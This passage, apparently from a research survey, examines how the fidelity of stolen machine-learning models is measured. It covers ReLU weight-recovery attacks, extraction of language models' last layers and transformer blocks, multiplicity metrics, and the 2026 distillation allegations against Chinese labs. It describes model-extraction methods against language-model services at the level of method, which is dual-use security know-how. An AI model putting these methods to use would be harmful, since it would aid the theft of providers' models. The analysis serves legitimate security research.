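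Small networks of this kind are poor at CIFAR-10, and the victims trained on it had accuracies between 29.2% and 45.9%. The attack still achieved 100% agreement with those that had fewer than 200,000 weights. One of them was only 40.3% accurate, so its copy reproduced its many errors too.

The attack works only on a victim with one hidden layer that has fewer neurons than there are input values. The attacker must also be able to submit arbitrary numerical inputs and see, in 64-bit precision, the raw scores behind the probabilities. Returning only the top class, or slightly altering the probabilities, defeats the attack.

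About one slope estimate in 10,000 was wrong, and a single wrong weight could distort a neuron's bias and so affect every input. Jagielski and colleagues reduced the damage by keeping the recovered first-layer weights and using training to correct the biases and the output layer. In their worst case, this raised fidelity from 80% to 99.75%.

Deeper networks are even harder to recover because the attacker must work out which layer each kink belongs to and can control the inputs to later neurons only indirectly, while rounding errors carry over from one layer to the next. According to *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026), one successor to this attack was 2^20 (about a million) times more accurate with 100 times fewer queries. Other researchers have extended recovery to deeper networks and to victims that return only hard labels, although one hard-label method takes exponential time.

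### Some networks are out of reach

No method can recover every network efficiently. Jagielski and colleagues prove this with a network that outputs zero everywhere except inside one small box of inputs. The box restricts k of the input values, each of which can take p levels, so there are p^k possible boxes. A query that returns zero rules out only one of them, so in the worst case the attacker has to try them all. With 8-bit pixels, p is 256, and a box that restricts ten pixels has 256^10 possible positions, or about 10^24.

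This result concerns functional equivalence, whereas high fidelity to the same network is trivial to achieve. A copy that always outputs zero would match the network on all but about one in 10^24 uniformly random inputs, and no realistic test set would expose the difference.

The proof that testing equivalence is NP-hard uses a similar construction, in which the input selects numbers from a list and the network gives a non-zero output only if they add up to a chosen total. Deciding whether this network ever differs from one that always outputs zero means deciding whether such a selection exists, which is a known NP-hard problem.

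Both proofs use networks designed to be hard to recover. They rule out a method that works on every network, but they don't show that networks trained in practice are hard to recover. Successful attacks assume that the victim has no such hidden regions.

### How to score a recovered network

Once a copy matches the victim on every test label, label agreement can't distinguish a good recovery from a better one. Researchers therefore compare the raw outputs. *Navigating the Deep* (2025), which attacks deeper ReLU networks, calls a copy (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if

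Pr[ |copy(x) − victim(x)| / |victim(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

The relative difference is at most ε on all but a share δ of the inputs. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025), which studies a variant of ReLU with a learned slope for negative values, uses the stricter case where δ is 0, so ε bounds the worst-case difference. Full functional equivalence would require both ε and δ to be 0 over all possible inputs.

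A second way is to compare the weights, after matching up neurons that appear in a different order and removing differences of scale.

A copy can agree closely with its victim even when the weight recovery behind it was less accurate. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, rebuilt networks by combining partial weight recovery with training on hard labels. On their two smallest artificial victims, agreement on unseen inputs ranged from 98.90% to 99.92%. When they withheld the victim's weights from the step that assigns signs to neurons, the signs became less accurate, but final agreement remained high because training compensated for errors in the recovered weights. Their copies of two CIFAR-10 classifiers reached only 56.40% and 58.29% agreement, even with privileged access to the victim's internals during recovery.

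### Parts of language models

Attacks on ReLU classifiers do not carry over directly to large language models. Language models take words or word fragments (tokens) as input, so an attacker cannot move the input smoothly along a line. They also contain other kinds of components, are far larger, and return outputs of limited precision.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) instead worked backwards from the output. A language model condenses the text so far into a hidden vector of h numbers. Its last layer, a matrix W, turns these into one score for every token in the vocabulary. In one version of Meta's LLaMA model, 4,096 hidden numbers become 32,000 scores. Because every list of scores is derived from h numbers, only h of the lists can be independent of one another. Researchers can therefore find h by counting the independent lists, and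 can use those lists to recover W, except for an unknown mixing of the hidden numbers that the rest of the model could undo.

The researchers recovered the whole last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and found that their hidden sizes were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the exact hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000 in queries. OpenAI approved extracting the layers beforehand and helped confirm that the approach worked. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to make the attack harder or more expensive.

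Label agreement can't be used to score this result, because a last layer alone can't answer a prompt. Carlini and colleagues instead found the linear transformation that best aligned the recovered matrix with the true one, then computed the root-mean-square error, a typical size for the remaining difference between weights. On six models with public weights, the error ranged from 0.00003 to 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for random weights. Their estimate of the hidden size was off by at most one for five of the six models. For GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, and further analysis showed that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

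By December 2026, researchers could recover a complete transformer block, the unit that language models stack. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered blocks with up to 1,049,088 weights, succeeding in all 72 runs. The largest block took about one query for every four weights, which is possible because each query returns 256 numbers.

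The copies' relative output error on unseen random inputs was at most about two parts in 10^15 when the victim computed in 64-bit arithmetic. It rose to 0.11% and 0.82% in two 16-bit formats, which matter more in practice because deployed models often use them. The copied weights were sometimes less accurate than the outputs. In one small block running in the coarser 16-bit format, output error was about 0.5%, but the worst neuron's weights were off by 8.9%.

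The attacker in these experiments knew the block's architecture, could submit arbitrary vectors instead of tokens, and saw the block's output directly. A customer of a commercial language model can't submit such vectors or see a block's output. The blocks also had random weights and performed no task, so the experiments could measure fidelity but not accuracy. Zheng and colleagues leave attacks on trained language models and on several blocks at once to future work.

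## What does a high fidelity score leave untested?

A high fidelity score shows that a copy usually agrees with its victim on one set of inputs, under one definition of agreement. On other inputs the two may disagree far more often, and their probabilities may differ widely even where their labels match. The score also doesn't show which inputs they disagree on, so two copies with 96% fidelity can differ from the victim in their outputs for different groups of people.

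### Test data can miss part of the model

Jagielski and colleagues' definition of fidelity does not specify the distribution of inputs on which to measure it. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) measured each copy's agreement with the victim both on ordinary test data, which resemble what the victim normally receives, and on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole range of possible values. Agreement on uniform inputs estimates the share of the input space on which the two models match.

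Some of their victims were decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input until the input reaches a leaf, an end point with a fixed answer. The researchers changed one feature of an input at a time and checked whether the input had moved to another leaf. They told leaves apart by the label and confidence the service returned, but many leaves shared the same pair. A spam-filtering tree had 219 leaves and only 78 distinct pairs, so the attack missed some of the tree's tests.

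| Victim tree | Agreement on test data | Agreement on uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 87.20% | 100.00% |
| Steak survey | 92.45% | 86.40% |

The copy of the spam filter had a perfect score on uniform inputs but disagreed with its victim on about one test email in eight. Real emails probably fall in a small part of the input space, so a region can contain many emails but have so little volume that uniform inputs rarely land there. The copy of the steak tree instead did worse on uniform inputs than on survey responses, because it lacked leaves that few respondents reach.

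In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that use a model's explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) warn that a test set can miss parts of a model's function. Suppose a lender's decision tree has a separate branch for applicants over 90, and the test set contains none. The copy could return anything for those applicants without lowering its fidelity score. Oksuz and colleagues therefore prefer uniformly sampled test inputs when researchers claim to have recovered a model's whole function.

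*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025), which they cite for this practice, provides little evidence that the choice between uniform inputs and test data matters. Khouna and colleagues attacked random forests, which combine many decision trees, and scored the copies on 3,000 uniform inputs and on test data. The two scores never differed by more than 0.02, and where they differed, the score on test data was lower. But the data had only five features, and most of the copies were almost perfect.

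Uniform inputs can also miss a branch. If it covers 0.01% of the input space, 3,000 uniform inputs have about a 74% chance of missing it. The two samples can miss different parts of the input space, so it makes sense to report fidelity on both.

Khouna and colleagues' own attack avoids sampling. It needs a service that returns counterfactual explanations, which give the nearest input with a different prediction. The attacker starts with a box containing every possible input and requests a counterfactual for its centre. If one exists, it reveals a boundary, and the attacker splits the box there and repeats the process on each part. If none exists, every input in the box has the same label. When no boxes remain, the attacker has a proof of functional equivalence instead of an estimate. For forests of 5 to 100 trees, this took between 74 and 148 queries on average. The service must find the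 exact nearest counterfactual within any box the attacker chooses.

An average can hide cases of low agreement even when the evaluation distribution is appropriate. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) gives an example from outside model theft, using local surrogates, which are simple models fitted around one input to explain a complex model's decision there. One surrogate agreed with its target more closely at points some distance from that input. Most of the test points were at such distances, so the average, though correct for the points it covered, was a poor guide to agreement at the input itself. Similarly, a copy's overall fidelity is a poor guide to its agreement with the victim on a rare disease or a small group of customers.

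### The same label with different probabilities

Label agreement compares only the top class. To compare whole probability vectors, Tramèr and colleagues used the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × Σ |copy's probability for class i − victim's probability for class i|

The sum runs over the classes. The distance is 0 if the two vectors are identical and 1 if the models put all their probability on different classes. Here is a small example with two images and three classes (cat, dog and fox):

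| | Victim | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.46, 0.49, 0.05 |
| Image 2 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.88, 0.07, 0.05 |
| Label agreement | | 100% | 50% |
| Average distance | | 0.375 | 0.03 |

Copy A labels both images "cat", as the victim does, so its label agreement is perfect. But its confidence is near 100% on the image where the victim's is low, and low on the image where the victim's is high. Copy B's probabilities are almost the same as the victim's, but its label agreement is only 50% because a shift of 0.04 changed the top class of the first image. Label agreement therefore ranks Copy A higher, while a comparison of probabilities ranks Copy B higher.

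An attacker who only wants labels would choose copy A, while one planning membership inference would choose copy B.

Tramèr and colleagues copied a victim model that recognised the faces of 40 people. They sent it 41,216 queries, a tenth as many as it had weights, and the copy's probabilities were within about 0.001 of the victim's by total variation distance. They then used the copy for model inversion, which searches for the image that a model most confidently assigns to a given person. The reconstructed faces looked the same as those obtained from the victim, and the attack used about a twentieth of the queries needed to run the search on the victim for all 40 people. Label agreement alone could not have shown that the copy was good enough for this, because the search follows small changes in probability that leave the top class unchanged.

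Two models can also give the same answers while relying on different features of the input. Some of the attacks Oksuz and colleagues review therefore compare explanations too, for example by measuring the squared difference between the two models' maps of important image regions. Oksuz and colleagues recommend that researchers state whether success means matching labels, recovering weights or matching explanations. Free text has no top class to compare, so measuring fidelity depends more on the similarity function.

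### Why published transferability scores are hard to compare

High fidelity on test images says little about whether an attacker can use the copy to fool the victim, since copies that agree with their victim on most test images can agree much less on adversarial ones. Transferability measures this directly:

transferability = (inputs that fool both models) / (inputs that fool the copy)

Suppose an attacker alters 100 images. Sixty fool the copy, and 45 of those also fool the victim. Transferability is then 45/60, or 75%. A paper that divided by all 100 attempts would report 45% for the same attack.

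In *DeepSteal*, Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021) report the victim's accuracy on adversarial images instead of transferability. They recovered some of the victim's weight bits through a hardware flaw in computer memory, used them to help train a copy, and made adversarial images on the copy. The victim's accuracy on those images fell to between 1% and 2%. Low accuracy means a successful attack, but the errors include images that the victim would have misclassified without any alteration, so the figure can't be converted into transferability without the results for individual images.

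*Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* reports two measures of how often an attack fools the victim. One counts any change in the victim's answer. The stricter one also requires the copy to reproduce which class lies on the far side of the victim's decision boundary. The looser measure can overstate the attacker's success when the victim's answers are random, since they may change by chance.

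The largest source of variation is probably the size of the alteration. Its maximum ranged from 0.01 to 0.90 in the 12 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues compared, and one paper tried eight sizes between 0.05 and 0.90. If pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white, an alteration of 0.01 is practically invisible, while one of 0.90 can turn a nearly black pixel nearly white. The method also varied. Eight papers used the fast gradient sign method, which alters the image in a single step, and seven used projected gradient descent, which takes many smaller steps. Three of these papers used both.

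Oliynyk and colleagues warn that these settings may affect the score more than the stealing method does, and conclude that the published scores can't be used to compare attacks. They advise researchers to use the benchmarks and stronger attacks that specialists in adversarial inputs have developed.

A useful control would be to generate alterations by the same method on an unrelated model trained for the same task. If these fooled the victim almost as often, the stolen copy would have added little to the attack.

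### What 47 papers report

In their review, Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers on stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of them about image classifiers. No measure appeared in all 47. Accuracy was the most common, and fidelity was often missing. The reviewers recommend reporting both, along with the victim's accuracy, because a copy with 85% accuracy is impressive if the victim has 86% but much less so if the victim has 97%.

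Even papers with the same measure are often not comparable, because their attackers start with different knowledge. The reviewers sorted attacks by three things:

- the attacker's data (the victim's original data, other data from the same field, unrelated data or no real data at all)
- the victim's output (labels, probabilities or explanations)
- whether the copy has the same architecture as the victim

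This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 scenarios. A quarter of them had no papers, and none had more than 11. Few papers specified their scenario explicitly, so the reviewers usually had to infer it from the experiments.

Starting from pre-trained weights can change fidelity considerably, but only seven of the 47 papers mention whether the victim did, and only 18 mention whether the copy did. The tasks are also narrow, with 45 of the papers using CIFAR-10 or one of two collections of small greyscale images, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. High fidelity on these is weak evidence of high fidelity on larger and more difficult tasks.

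Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that researchers compare a new attack with earlier ones from the same scenario, leave any predefined test set intact, and relate the number of queries to the difficulty of the victim's task. They also recommend counting any queries used to label a validation set. These steps would make fidelity scores easier to compare, but they would not show what happens on the inputs where the copy and the victim disagree.

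### Many different copies can have the same fidelity

In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji examine how much copies differ from one another when they fit the victim's answers about equally well. They borrow the idea of a Rashomon set, which contains every model whose average error is within a small tolerance ε of a reference model's.

A neural network's Rashomon set is too large to list, so Baltz and colleagues sampled it with dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons. Developers normally use dropout during training, but the researchers applied it to a finished copy, and each random selection produced a slightly different network. They used ten dropout rates from 0.01 to 0.10 and sampled 5,000 networks at each rate, or 500 for a text task that needed more computing time.

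They then computed two measures, which Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, had introduced for ordinary classifiers. With h₀ as the reference model and h as any other model in the set:

discrepancy = the largest value, over all h, of (1/n) × Σ 1[h(x) ≠ h₀(x)]

ambiguity = (1/n) × Σ 1[at least one h has h(x) ≠ h₀(x)]

Discrepancy is the largest share of labels that could change if someone replaced the reference model with one other model from the set. Ambiguity is the share of inputs whose label would change under at least one of those models. Ambiguity can be much larger than discrepancy. Suppose there are 100 images and 50 alternative models, and each model changes the labels of two images that no other model changes. Then discrepancy is 2% and ambiguity is 100%.

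Baltz and colleagues trained one victim for each task and copied it with two attacks, Knockoff Nets and one that trained the copy on the probabilities the victim returned for a separate set of inputs. The copy and the victim had the same kind of architecture. The table gives results for three tasks based on US census data and one based on chest X-rays. The ambiguity and discrepancy figures cover dropout rates up to 0.03 for the census tasks and all ten rates for the X-ray task.

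| Task | Fidelity | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | above 0.91 or mostly above 0.85, depending on the attack | 0.20 to 0.74 | 0.08 to 0.10 |
| Employment | about 0.95 | 0.28 to 0.65 | 0.038 to 0.05 |
| Living in the same home as a year ago | above 0.94 | 0.40 to 1.00 | close to 0 |
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST) | about 0.96 | 0.30 to 0.74 | below 0.044 |

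The result is clearest on the X-ray task, where fidelity stayed near 0.96 at every dropout rate while ambiguity rose from 0.303 to 0.720 for the Knockoff Nets copy and from 0.329 to 0.737 for the other copy. The text task, which used the language model BERT to classify the sentiment of financial news, showed the same pattern. Fidelity stayed between 0.92 and 0.95, while ambiguity rose from about 0.15 to 0.87 for one attack and 0.77 for the other.

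Ambiguity was also high on breast ultrasound images, passing 0.80 at a dropout rate of 0.03, but the copy there was worse, with a fidelity of only about 0.81. That result is therefore weaker evidence of what a high fidelity score leaves untested.

Baltz and colleagues also measured how much the probabilities varied, using a score from Hsu and Calmon's *Rashomon Capacity* (2022). The score is 2 to the power C, where C is 0 if every model in the set returns the same probabilities for an input. The score can't be less than 1, but the values Baltz and colleagues published are, so they are presumably values of C, which can be at most 1 for two classes. On the income task, the published value rose from 0.22 to 0.69 for one attack as dropout increased, so the models often differed in their confidence as well as their labels.

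### Who gets a different answer

For the census tasks, Baltz and colleagues compared how the sampled copies treated White and Black people. Their measures included statistical parity, which is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions, and equal opportunity, which is the same difference among only the people for whom the positive answer is correct.

These gaps varied among copies with similar fidelity. According to the results section, they varied most on the income and employment tasks and stayed fairly constant on the task about moving home. The discussion section, however, lists the income and moving tasks as the most variable. Only the income task is among the most variable in both sections, so it is the safest evidence for the finding.

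Fidelity can't rule out such changes because it doesn't depend on which people the copy and the victim disagree about. Suppose a lender's model assesses 1,000 people, 100 of them from a minority group, and a copy disagrees with it on 40 people, for a fidelity of 96%. If the disagreements are spread evenly, they affect four people in the minority group. But if all 40 are minority applicants whom the victim approved and the copy rejects, that group's approval rate falls by 40 percentage points. In general, the change in a group's rate can be as large as the overall disagreement rate divided by the group's share of the population, so the same fidelity score allows larger changes in smaller groups.

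### How much does high ambiguity prove?

An input counts as ambiguous if even one sampled model changes its label, so the ambiguity figures can be high even when such changes are rare. Suppose each sampled model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the label of a particular X-ray. The chance that the X-ray counts as ambiguous is then about 1% with ten models, 39% with 500, and 99% with 5,000. The text task used 500 models and the other tasks used 5,000, so their ambiguity figures are not directly comparable.

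Discrepancy limits how often the models could have changed a label. No sampled model changed more than 4.35% of the X-ray labels, so the average model can't have either. At the highest dropout rate, about 74% of the images were ambiguous for one of the attacks. If all the changes fell on those images, each image received a different label from at most 4.35/73.7, or about 6%, of the models on average. Most of the "ambiguous" X-rays therefore had the same label under the great majority of models.

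High fidelity limits discrepancy. If two copies each disagree with the victim on 4% of inputs, they can disagree with each other on at most 8%. Ambiguity has no such limit, because each new copy can disagree on different inputs.

Ambiguity is measured over the whole Rashomon set, and Hsu, Li and colleagues point out in *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024), which developed the dropout method, that any sample from the set gives an underestimate. A larger sample gets closer to the true value, so the growth of ambiguity is not an error. The measure is cautious because it counts an input if even one near-equivalent model labels it differently. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) offers a practical reading, in which ambiguity is the share of cases a hospital would have to set aside if it refused to rely on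 any prediction that a competing model contradicted.

This defence works only if the sampled models are near-equivalent. Hsu and colleagues note that including worse-performing models exaggerates the variation, so researchers have to filter models by their error. Baltz and colleagues mention this filter for the text task but don't state the tolerance, ε, which can matter a great deal. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Survival Models* (2025), which concerns forecasts of when equipment needs maintenance, a strict tolerance left only one model in the set for one dataset, and variation was low. Raising ε to 0.05 admitted 4,135 models for another dataset, and ambiguity reached between 0.85 and 1 on all but one dataset.

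For individual decisions, the share of models that disagree is more informative than whether any of them does. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a conflict ratio for each person and a related measure for the whole dataset. They were writing about AI systems that make decisions about people, but the ratio also suits stolen copies. It would distinguish an X-ray that one model in 5,000 relabels from one that half of them relabel, whereas ambiguity counts both the same.

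Baltz and colleagues acknowledge that dropout explores only the neighbourhood of the extracted copy, so it may miss very different copies that fit the victim equally well. They also used one type of architecture for each kind of data, matched to the victim's, and they expect that mixing architectures would increase the variation. For both reasons, they regard their results as conservative. They leave open whether the copies differ in their explanations, in how well their confidence matches their accuracy, or in how well adversarial inputs transfer.

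"Conservative" reasonably describes how much copies could vary, but the experiment is weaker evidence of how much they vary in practice. All the sampled models are altered versions of a single copy, which an attacker would normally use without switching off any neurons. Repeating the whole attack with new random seeds would give a better idea of how much real copies differ, although it would take far more computing time.

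The other missing comparison is with the victim. Ordinary networks have Rashomon sets too, so applying the same dropout to the victim might change just as many labels. In that case, the high ambiguity would reflect the task and the type of network, and wouldn't be evidence that the theft produced an unfaithful copy. Baltz and colleagues applied dropout only to the copies, so their results don't rule this out.

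## How much of the copy's ability came from the victim?

A copy can have high accuracy and high fidelity even if it learned almost nothing from the victim. Its ability may come from the attacker's own images, from public labels or from earlier training on other data. To isolate the victim's contribution, researchers need a control, a second model that the same attacker trains in the same way on the same data but without the victim's answers. The difference between the two models' scores is what the victim added. The same method works for encoders and other victims that return something other than labels.

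The victim adds little to the copy's ability when the attacker already has good data and another source of labels, and much more when the attacker has neither. The figures AI companies published in 2026 about the distillation of their language models don't include a control for the victim's contribution.

### High fidelity without a single query

Jagielski and colleagues ran this control on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million public training pictures in 1,000 classes. Their victim had learned from a billion Instagram pictures that the attacker could not obtain. The copies learned from the probabilities the victim returned for the ImageNet pictures, while the control models learned from ImageNet's public labels. The researchers counted the attack as a success only if the victim's probabilities produced a better model than the labels did.

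The table first gives top-5 accuracy, the share of test pictures whose correct class is among the model's five highest-ranked classes. It then gives top-5 fidelity, presumably the share for which the victim's top class is among those five.

| Model and share of pictures used | Public labels (control) | Victim's answers | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2-50, 10% | 81.86% / 82.95% | 82.71% / 84.18% | 0.85 / 1.23 |
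| ResNet-v2-200, 10% | 83.50% / 84.96% | 84.81% / 86.36% | 1.31 / 1.40 |
| ResNet-v2-50, all | 92.45% / 93.93% | 93.00% / 94.64% | 0.55 / 0.71 |
| ResNet-v2-200, all | 93.70% / 95.11% | 94.26% / 96.24% | 0.56 / 1.13 |

The control in the last row never queried the victim but still had a fidelity of 95.11% to it, because two good classifiers are both right about most pictures. The copy's fidelity of 96.24% therefore overstates the theft when reported alone. The victim's answers added only 1.13 points of fidelity and 0.56 points of accuracy. The victim's top-5 accuracy was 97.2%, 3.5 points above the control's, so its answers closed about a sixth of that gap.

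With a tenth of the pictures, the same network gained more from the victim, adding 1.31 points of accuracy and 1.40 of fidelity. Using all the pictures instead of a tenth mattered far more, raising accuracy by 10.2 points with public labels alone. An attacker who sent 1.3 million queries instead of 130,000 therefore got a much better copy, but less of its accuracy came from the victim.

The control also has to match the attacker's training method. Jagielski and colleagues added a second training task, in which the network predicts whether a picture has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This task needs no labels, so the attacker can use the other 90% of the pictures without querying the victim. It raised the fidelity of the ResNet-v2-200 control from 84.96% to 86.29% with no new information about the victim. That is almost level with the copy that was trained on the victim's answers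 without the rotation task (86.36%).

A copy with both the victim's answers and the rotation task reached 88.16%. That is 3.20 points above the plain control, but only 1.87 points above the control with the rotation task. The second comparison is the fair one because both models had the rotation task.

The paper's text gives gains of 1.0 and 1.9 points for the 10% condition, but its table gives 0.85 and 1.31. The gains in the text are probably for top-1 accuracy, which counts only the highest-ranked class. The best copy scored 64.5% and its matching control 62.5%, apparently on the same measure.

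The copy still differs from the control in one way, because it trained on the victim's probabilities while the control trained on ImageNet's single label for each picture. Some of the copy's gain may come from using probabilities instead of single labels, and another model's probabilities might have worked as well.

### The victim as a labelling service

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, separated the value of the victim's labels from the value of its probabilities. They compared models trained on the victim's probabilities, on only its top predicted class, and on the correct labels without using the victim. In each case the attacker had a random share of the victim's training data.

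One victim classified CIFAR-10 images with 95.54% accuracy. The other, a version of the language model BERT, had 83.64% accuracy on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With 10% of the training data, copies trained on the probabilities reached 79.21% on CIFAR-10 and 77.85% on MNLI. With 50%, they reached 92.09% and 81.94%.

Models trained on the correct labels did about as well as copies that saw only the victim's top class. Copies trained on the victim's full probabilities did about 4% better when the attacker had little data, but this advantage disappeared as the attacker's share of the data grew. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the victim is mainly a "labeling oracle", a service that labels data the attacker already has.

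The design made this result likely, at least for CIFAR-10. The attacker queried the victim with the victim's own training images, and a network this accurate usually classifies nearly all of those correctly. The victim's labels would then have been almost identical to the correct ones. The experiment also measured only accuracy, so the victim's answers may still have raised the copy's fidelity.

Attackers without relevant data depend on the victim much more. The house-number copy that Khaled and colleagues trained on everyday pictures is an extreme case. Without the victim's answers, those pictures contain no information about which digit is which, so a control could only guess, and nearly all of the copy's 84.29% accuracy came from the victim.

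Shafran and colleagues tested how much such unrelated queries help by giving the attacker part of the CIFAR-10 training set and filling the rest of the query budget with other images. An attacker who already had half the training data gained at most 1.4% on CIFAR-10 and at most 0.6% on MNLI. Attackers with less data gained more, but they approached the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10 in only two cases. In one, the extra images came from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with related classes. In the other, the attacker generated 20 million queries.

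The researchers then modified the victims to return plausible but false answers whenever their confidence in an input was low. The victims still returned real answers to most ordinary inputs but gave false answers to most unrelated ones. The attacker's accuracy fell close to, and sometimes below, what it would have been without the extra queries. The effect was weaker for some of the MNLI queries, which resembled the real data more closely. So an unmodified victim's answers to unrelated inputs contain useful information about its task, which an attacker with no better data can exploit.

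The chance that a random input gets a useful answer is harder to estimate. Shafran and colleagues put it at 0.00001% for the CIFAR-10 victim, counting an answer as useful if the victim was highly confident in it. But they got this figure after adjusting the victim to be less confident overall. Without the adjustment, 59% of random inputs passed the same test.

### Pre-trained copies

Much of a copy's ability can also come from public pre-training. Raj and Varma tried both a large copy, ViT-L/16, and a small one, ResNet-18, which was pre-trained on less than a tenth as many images. The table compares the two copies in attacks on the same ResNet-18 victims, listing accuracy first and fidelity second.

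| Task | Victim accuracy | ResNet-18 copy | ViT-L/16 copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.74% | 67.02% / 69.42% | 82.97% / 73.20% |
| Indoor-67 (types of room) | 54.70% | 28.06% / 41.94% | 36.87% / 40.22% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 67.75% | 18.83% / 25.27% | 47.42% / 46.23% |

On CIFAR-10, the stronger copy was 16 points more accurate than the small copy and surpassed the victim's accuracy, but its fidelity to the victim was less than 4 points higher. On Indoor-67, the stronger copy was about 9 points more accurate than the small one but agreed with the victim slightly less often. Both copies in each comparison had the same victim and query budget, so the differences come from what the attacker supplied.

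Raj and Varma trained only the last layer of the ViT-L/16 copy on the victim's answers and left the rest unchanged from its public pre-training. The copy learned from those answers how to sort features it could already detect into the victim's classes.

Another experiment tested the attack on six CIFAR-10 victims of different designs, with accuracies between 96.54% and 98.42%. The ViT-L/16 copies reached between 91.48% and 94.74%. Once the victim's labels are good enough, the copy's own features and the choice of query images probably limit its accuracy more than the victim does.

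Raj and Varma report no control without the victim. In a suitable control, people would sort the same query pictures into the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and ViT-L/16's last layer would be trained on their labels. If that model did about as well as the stolen copy, the victim would have contributed only the labelling.

### Is cheap labelling what the attacker steals?

Labels cost money, so an attacker who gets them from the victim gains something even if the copy is no better than a model trained on purchased labels. Shafran and colleagues estimate that labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost $2,000 to $2,400, or four cents an image at the higher price. An attack with 20 million generated queries would cost less than $2,400 only if each query cost less than $0.00012.

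They also calculate that an attacker with only 3,000 images would break even at 80 cents per query. This overstates the savings because it compares a poor copy with a good victim. Even twice as many images gave an accuracy of only about 79%. People could label the same 3,000 images for $120, so querying the victim would save the attacker at most $120 on labels.

Whether this saving counts as theft depends on what the attacker could have done without the victim. An attacker with no other source of labels got nearly all of the copy's ability from the victim, while one who could have bought labels saved the difference in price and perhaps gained a few points of accuracy. When anyone can buy labels cheaply, the comparison with bought labels is more informative because it shows what the attacker could not have got elsewhere.

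Collecting data sometimes costs more than labeling it. Shafran and colleagues give the example of medical data, which requires costly equipment and long dealings with suppliers. An attacker who can copy the model without the scans therefore saves far more than one who has already paid for them.

For language models, the equivalent of a label may be a worked solution. According to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor earn billions of dollars by paying experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Training on another model's solutions is far cheaper. Much of what a lab gains from distillation could therefore be saved labour, even if the lab could have bought equally good solutions from people.

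### What the 2026 disclosures count

In February, Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Later counts are higher. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the online companion to a US think tank's report of October 2026, adds at least 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of news coverage, gives 151 million for a single Alibaba campaign.

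SCSP stresses that the query counts it lists are the provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them. Even exact counts would measure the number of queries, not how much ability passed to the other model. In the ImageNet experiment, the gain from the victim was smaller with ten times as many queries.

A count also combines very different uses. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A model trained this way could become more capable without imitating Claude's answers, so its functionality would rise more than its fidelity. OpenAI's disclosure *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* concerns attempts to extract the private reasoning its models produce before answering. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI blamed Moonshot.

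Anthropic goes beyond the counts and argues that the Chinese labs' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models." In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI go further and call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are stronger evidence of effort than of results.

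Their account of DeepSeek also has a timing problem. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after R1's release in January 2025. They can't explain the performance that made R1 famous, although DeepSeek could have used them for later versions.

The published material covers the accused companies' side less fully. SCSP notes a denial from Alibaba, but it concerns a separate allegation about the supply of GPUs. When US officials accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by distillation, outside researchers objected that there was no evidence for it, and some credited the model's technical innovations instead (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). They objected in July, about two months before the agencies alleged that Moonshot had used large amounts of data from Claude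 Fable 5 to train K3.

SCSP reports that K3 scored 158 on an index of many benchmarks, compared with 163 for Claude Fable 5. Like a copy's raw accuracy, the scores show that the two models have similar abilities but not why. SCSP accepts that benchmarks can't separate a lab's own progress from the effects of distillation. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, also concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a campaign improved a model.

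### Estimates of what distillation contributed

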